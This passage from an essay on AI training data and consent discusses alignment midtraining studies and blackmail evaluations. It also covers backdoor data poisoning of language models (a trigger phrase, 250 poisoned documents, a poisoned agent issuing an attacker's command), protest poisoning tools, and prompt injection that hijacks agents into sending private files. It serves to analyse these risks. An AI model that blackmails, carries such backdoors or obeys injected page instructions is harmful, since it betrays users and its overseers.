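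OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives reason to doubt even the general mechanism. In March 2026, OpenAI researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, and trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which AIs behaved well. They trained a second copy on as many documents in which AIs behaved badly, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three copies further in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but gave them no safety training.

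On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copy trained on good behavior did best and the one trained on bad behavior did worst. On most of the more realistic chat tests, those two copies scored about the same. When the models acted as agents, all three had similar average scores.

Blackmail was an exception. The copy trained on good behavior did better than the one trained on bad behavior, which agrees with Anthropic's result, but both did better than the copy trained on neither. The researchers suggest that any text about AI alignment may make the subject more prominent to a model, however the AIs in it behave. If so, critical news about a developer's scraping wouldn't necessarily make its models behave worse.

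The two companies' results are not directly comparable. OpenAI used one set of fictional scenarios and no safety training, while Anthropic's documents explained Claude's principles at length. Lindsey (2026) writes for an Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. A model that had read a lot about data consent might therefore answer questions about consent better without behaving differently elsewhere. Neither company trained a model on text about a developer's data practices, so the evidence that those practices affect its models in this way is weak.

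### Poisoned data as protest

Some people who can't keep crawlers out publish text or images meant to damage any model that trains on them. Security researchers call this data poisoning.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other organisations published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which showed that a small amount of text can poison a language model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model write nonsense whenever a certain phrase appeared. A hundred documents did not work reliably at any size, but 250 did at every size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker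 needed to control a percentage of the corpus. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the tokens.

The poisoned documents all taught the model the same response to the same phrase, whereas 250 authors protesting separately would probably all write different things, so the result doesn't show that they could ruin a chatbot. Their pages would also have to pass a developer's filters. About 1.2 percent of the documents in Olmo 3's original pool reached its main corpus. If poisoned pages passed at the same rate, protesters would have to publish about 20,000 for 250 to get through, though the real rate could be higher or lower.

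Anthropic likewise argues that attackers have struggled more to get their material into a corpus than to produce enough of it. The company says it is unclear whether the finding holds for larger models or more harmful behavior.

A later study suggests that further training on clean data may not remove the damage. *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that researchers from Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic poisoned 0.1 percent of the training text for models with up to 4 billion parameters. They then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that write computer commands. In tests designed to trigger the hidden behavior, the largest model wrote the attacker's command for 92.7 percent of prompts.

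That figure is less alarming than it looks, because a prompt counted if any one of 32 attempts produced the command. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 8 percent. The amount of poison was also large. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 0.1 percent is 15 billion tokens, or 15 million pages of 1,000 tokens each, which is more than most protesters could publish.

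Honoring refusals would reduce data poisoning only if people poison data partly because refusals are ignored. Ignored refusals are part of the motive for Nightshade, a free tool that a University of Chicago team released in January 2024. It alters artists' images in ways that people barely notice but that can mislead a model trained on them. The team says it wants to make training on unlicensed images more expensive for companies that disregard opt-outs, so that paying artists becomes a reasonable alternative, and that it doesn't aim to break models.

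Miasma, a program for website owners, sends poisoned training data to AI scrapers. According to its documentation, if you have a public website, AI companies "are already stealing your work". This complaint about consent concerns scraping in general, not only scraping that ignores a refusal.

Miasma's poisoned data comes from Poison Fountain, a project whose members regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it. According to Futurism, the project started in January 2026, and an insider said its members work for major US AI companies. If a developer honored every refusal, website owners might have less reason to install Miasma, but Poison Fountain's members would still object to the technology itself.

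Obeying robots.txt could also protect a developer from poisoned data. If a site operator puts poisoned text only on pages that robots.txt disallows for AI crawlers, a developer's crawler that follows the file won't collect it, though the developer might still get it from a data supplier whose crawler did.

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search answers repeated a false claim spread by activists that President Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributes the error partly to the AI's poor handling of multiple sources and partly to a Reddit community that invents stories for AI models to repeat. The claim probably came from pages retrieved for the answer rather than from training, so a model trained only on data used with consent could have made the same mistake.

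Neither Futurism nor Dellinger reports that poisoned training data measurably worsened a deployed model. Soon after Poison Fountain began, Futurism wrote that nobody knew how many sites would adopt it or whether companies could easily filter out its material. Outsiders would struggle to detect any damage because they can't compare a commercial model with a copy trained without the poison. The experiments are good evidence that poisoning can work, and statements by the makers of Nightshade and Miasma show that anger over scraping motivates some poisoning. But there is little evidence that such protests have changed a deployed model through its training data.

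Poisoning can also hurt people who had no part in the dispute. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". If someone tried to punish AI companies by publishing false accounts of coming off a drug, those accounts could harm patients who read them or relied on a chatbot that repeated them. The illness forum's members would have good reason not to protest this way, even if a developer had ignored their wishes.

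### How agents treat a site's rules

An AI agent can read a forum's rules on the page, as a human visitor can. By contrast, the software behind a user-triggered fetcher may check robots.txt before the model receives anything from the site. Once the page is open, the agent's response depends partly on how its developer trained it to treat people other than its user.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants Claude to help both the people it works for and society, without acting unethically or deceptively. The document asks Claude to care about creators' rights and not help people infringe them, but accepts that analysis, short quotations and parody are usually legitimate. It also asks Claude not to harm or deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for.

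OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The 2025 version requires models to respect creators and their intellectual property while still trying to help users. For example, a model should not supply the full lyrics of a copyrighted song. The Model Spec also says that models should not give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. Like Nissenbaum's theory, it holds that what counts as private depends partly on context.

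The two companies have similar rules about creators. These rules mainly limit what a model may write or help a user do. They don't require the developer to ask authors for permission before training, so a model could follow them fully even if its developer trained it on text taken against the authors' wishes.

Both companies tell their models to treat instructions in web pages and other outside material as information, not orders, so a notice on a web page doesn't bind them. This protects users, because attackers can put instructions in a page to take control of an agent and, for example, make it send them private files. A forum's request that AI systems leave its posts alone resembles such an attack, since it is also a stranger's text that conflicts with what the user has asked for. An agent that avoids hijacking by disregarding all such text will therefore ignore the forum's rule too.

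An agent could avoid both problems by treating the notice as evidence of what the members want. If a patient asks it to summarise the woman's thread, the notice is a weak reason to refuse, since the patient could have read the thread herself. It is a strong reason to stop, or at least to tell the company about the rule, if a company asks the agent to copy every thread into a training dataset. Both companies' rules allow this judgment but don't guarantee that an agent will make it.

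The tests of crawlers and assistants described earlier don't show whether agents follow such notices. An assistant could pass because its fetching software obeyed robots.txt, or fetch a closed page because the software never checked the file, regardless of how its model would have responded to a written notice it could read.

Even if agents did respect notices, this would not show that their developer's data practices were the cause. A company can set stricter rules for its models than it has followed itself, as Anthropic did when it asked Claude to care about creators' rights after downloading millions of pirated books. A company can also train on carefully licensed text without teaching its agents to respect a forum's customs. A developer that had worked out how to handle the forum's rule when collecting data could give its agents similar instructions, but would still have to train them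 to follow those instructions. This link has the least evidence of the three.
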